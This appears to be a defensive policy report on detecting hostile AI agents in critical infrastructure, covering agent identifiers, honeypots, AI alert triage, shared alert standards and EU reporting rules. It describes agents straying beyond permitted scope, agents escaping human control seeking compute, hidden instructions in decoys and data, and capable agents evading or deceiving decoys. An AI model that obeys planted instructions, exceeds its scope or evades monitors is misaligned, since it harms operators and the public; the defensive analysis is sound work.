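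Agent identifiers would add a record of which agent did what, and on whose behalf. Organisations that had never dealt with each other could compare their records. AI companies and other agent providers would issue the identifiers, infrastructure operators would demand them, and governments would require or subsidise their use. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give no total cost but expect operators to need new logging and access controls, as well as software to read the identifiers.

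Hostile agents have no reason to carry an identifier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most agents running on attackers' own models would lack one, and that an agent working through an ordinary web browser may look like a person. They argue that identifying legitimate agents would still leave less traffic to examine, and would also expose any that were hijacked.

This reply is stronger when more agents have identifiers. Suppose a utility deals with 1,000 legitimate agents and one hostile one that has no identifier. If 90 per cent of the legitimate agents have identifiers, the hostile one is among 101 without them. If only 10 per cent do, it is among 901. Several incompatible formats already exist, which could keep adoption low. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, partly because they expect agents to arrive there sooner than in industries with old control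 systems. Under that plan, waterworks and substations would probably get identifiers later.

An identifier also reveals little about an agent that stays within its permissions. Such an agent can do harm through steps that each look routine until someone reconstructs the whole sequence, much like an intruder who "lives off the land" by using a system's own legitimate tools.

### Decoys that nothing should touch

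A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, database or password, that has no legitimate use. Any contact with it is suspicious, so it produces almost no false alarms. A water company with forty tanks could add to its network a forty-first controller that operates no equipment. SCADA software would have no reason to contact it, but an intruder exploring the network might. Claude might also have contacted a decoy gateway at Monterrey.

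Decoys can also help show whether an intruder is an AI, which few other methods can do. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, put a decoy server on the internet and hid instructions in the text it displayed. A language model might follow them, but a person or a conventional program almost certainly would not. As a second test, the researchers measured how quickly each visitor replied. By early 2026 the server had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen came from possible AI agents, and both tests pointed to an AI in three of those. Autonomous attackers were rare among that server's visitors, most of whom were probably scanning for easy targets.

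A company could also use decoys to watch its own agents. If it places a decoy file outside the permitted scope of every agent it runs, any agent that opens the file has exceeded its instructions, whether someone hijacked it or it strayed on its own. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, putting decoys around resources that an agent outside human control would need, such as computing power and cryptocurrency.

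Their cost estimates cover a wide range:

| Type of decoy | Setup | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Fake passwords and files | About $50 | About $1,200 |
| Palisade's server | About $8,000 | About $2,000 |
| A full working computer for studying intruders | $67,000–$115,000 | $61,000–$120,000 |
| Amazon's worldwide network, MadPot | $5–15 million | $11–30 million |

A small utility could afford the cheapest kind of decoy. Larger decoy networks suit cloud companies and intelligence agencies, and Amazon's MadPot has already helped to expose campaigns by Volt Typhoon. Plant operators control the sites where industrial decoys would have to go, but they often lack the skills to build them, so they would need a partner.

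A decoy detects an intruder only if the intruder touches it, and a capable agent may recognise it or feed it misleading information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues answer that decoys should be one layer among several, and that even experts fall for them. In one study, professional security testers attacking a network sent 52 per cent of their commands to decoys. The testers were human, and nobody yet knows how well decoys will work on the best AI agents. The canary files that stopped the wiper at the larger Polish heating plant are an encouraging precedent.

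### AI that sorts the alerts

More detectors produce more alerts, and security teams already receive more than they review. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 per cent unreviewed. They propose using AI to filter and rank the alerts, gather the context and explain what probably happened. More of the existing evidence would then reach a person, although no new evidence would be created.

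In controlled tests, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and were more accurate. In a separate exercise, an AI system roughly halved the number of alerts that people had to review. Together, these gains could in principle clear the backlog in the study, where the average team reviews about 1,480 alerts a day. Halving the load would leave 2,242 alerts a day, and a team that needed 45 per cent less time for each could review about 2,690. A real control room might not do as well, because the tests covered office networks and independent evaluations are scarce.

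Industrial plants could benefit more than offices because few have staff who understand both the computers and the industrial process. But their alarms are ambiguous, which makes them harder to sort. Only 10 per cent of industrial control systems use any AI on process data.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want AI companies to develop these tools with defenders, but they don't estimate the cost. The dangers they list are the best case against the idea. A system meant to reduce alerts might dismiss real ones. An attacker could hide instructions in the data it reads, as researchers did with the calendar invitation, and its explanations may not match how it reached its conclusions. They recommend that people begin by checking every output and approving every critical action, then hand over routine decisions as the system proves reliable. That is sensible, but real attacks are rare, so a plant's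 operators could wait years to learn whether the system would recognise one.

### A common format for alerts

AI companies already publish warnings about attacks, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues find these warnings slow and inconsistent. Some name a product but not the model version, and few include details a defender could search for. The proposed standard would set common definitions and deadlines, and would specify what a warning should contain, including how much of the attack was automated.

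A useful shared alert would focus on evidence that is hard for an attacker to change. An agent can quickly change its internet address or rewrite a file, but it can't avoid the actions its goal requires. An intruder who wants a town's water tank to overflow has to get more water flowing in than out, whatever program sends the commands. A shared vocabulary for methods of attack already exists, and MITRE, a US research organisation, has used it to catalogue the GTG-1002 campaign.

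Associations of AI companies would write the first version of the standard, and established standards bodies could take it over later. The main expense would be staff time spent preparing alerts, for which there is no published estimate. Attackers can also read public alerts and adapt, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider a reason to publish quickly, while the information is still useful. They concede that companies might ignore a voluntary standard, and that it would need frequent revision because even "AI agent" has no settled definition.

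### An international exchange

Published alerts come after somebody has recognised an attack. The fifth proposal, an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, would combine weak signals from many companies to find attacks that none of them could recognise alone. Its members would be AI and cloud companies around the world, and national response teams and industry groups would contribute information and pass on warnings. The exchange would aim to protect the public as well as its members.

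One precedent for shared alerts is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share signs of online fraud. About 60 per cent of the signals its members receive are new to them. Another precedent is CRISP, a North American programme in which electricity companies install devices that automatically send network data to a central team in near real time. CRISP covers about 70 per cent of the electricity market. The US rule on internal monitoring, CIP-015-1, does not require such sharing.

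Governments could fund the exchange, or members could pay fees. Mittelsteadt and colleagues prefer public funding because fees would limit who could use the information. They do not estimate the cost, but they expect the exchange to need a great deal of computing power and storage.

Privacy is the hardest problem, since the useful data may include customers' conversations with an AI and the model's reasoning. Companies also worry about competition law, trade secrets and leaks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest techniques that let members compare data without revealing it, legal protection for those who share, and research into how little data would be enough. They argue from CRISP's success that these obstacles can be overcome.

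CRISP is an imperfect comparison because electricity companies share data about their own networks and get protection in return, while AI companies would share data about their customers, often to protect somebody else. The proposed members would also lack some of the most useful records. No AI or cloud company held the phone logs and router records that let CERT Polska link the Polish attacks. For attacks on small devices, the exchange would therefore depend heavily on its outside partners.

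### Guidance for plants that use AI

Governments have so far issued measures with narrower aims. In December 2025, the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with agencies from five other countries. It offers guidance to operators who choose to use AI in their plants but does not cover detecting an intruder's agent.

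The agencies advise operators to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and to log its inputs and outputs. The logs should record the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This separate identity is a simpler, internal version of an agent identifier, which an operator could introduce without waiting for an international standard. If forty tanks began filling early, the operator could check the list to see whether an AI scheduler ran any of them, and the logs to see what it had done.

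They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". When AI fails or performs badly, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.

Some devices now come with AI built in. The agencies want operators to negotiate contracts in which suppliers explain these features, disclose where the models run and give the operator control over switching them off. They also suggest asking whether the device can work without a constant internet connection. A small utility may have little power to negotiate any of this with a large supplier.

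### A duty to report in the European Union

According to a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report certain security problems since September 11, 2026 (*CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of products sold in the EU. ENISA runs the platform that receives the reports. The Act's security requirements for the products themselves apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland.

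The deadlines are 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). *Get Ready* by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explains that, until now, companies' disclosure of vulnerabilities was mainly voluntary.

This gives overseers reports that the proposed exchange could only request. A router maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must tell the authorities, even if no affected household has noticed anything. The authorities can then look for the same product elsewhere. However, the European Commission explains that a national response team may, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing a report to other countries' teams on security grounds.

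The duty to report begins only when the manufacturer knows about the problem. It would also do little about a manufacturer that runs a botnet itself, as Google believes Videostrong did. An agent that uses a stolen password, or persuades a home assistant to turn on a boiler, may not exploit any flaw in the device it controls, so the device's maker might have nothing to report.
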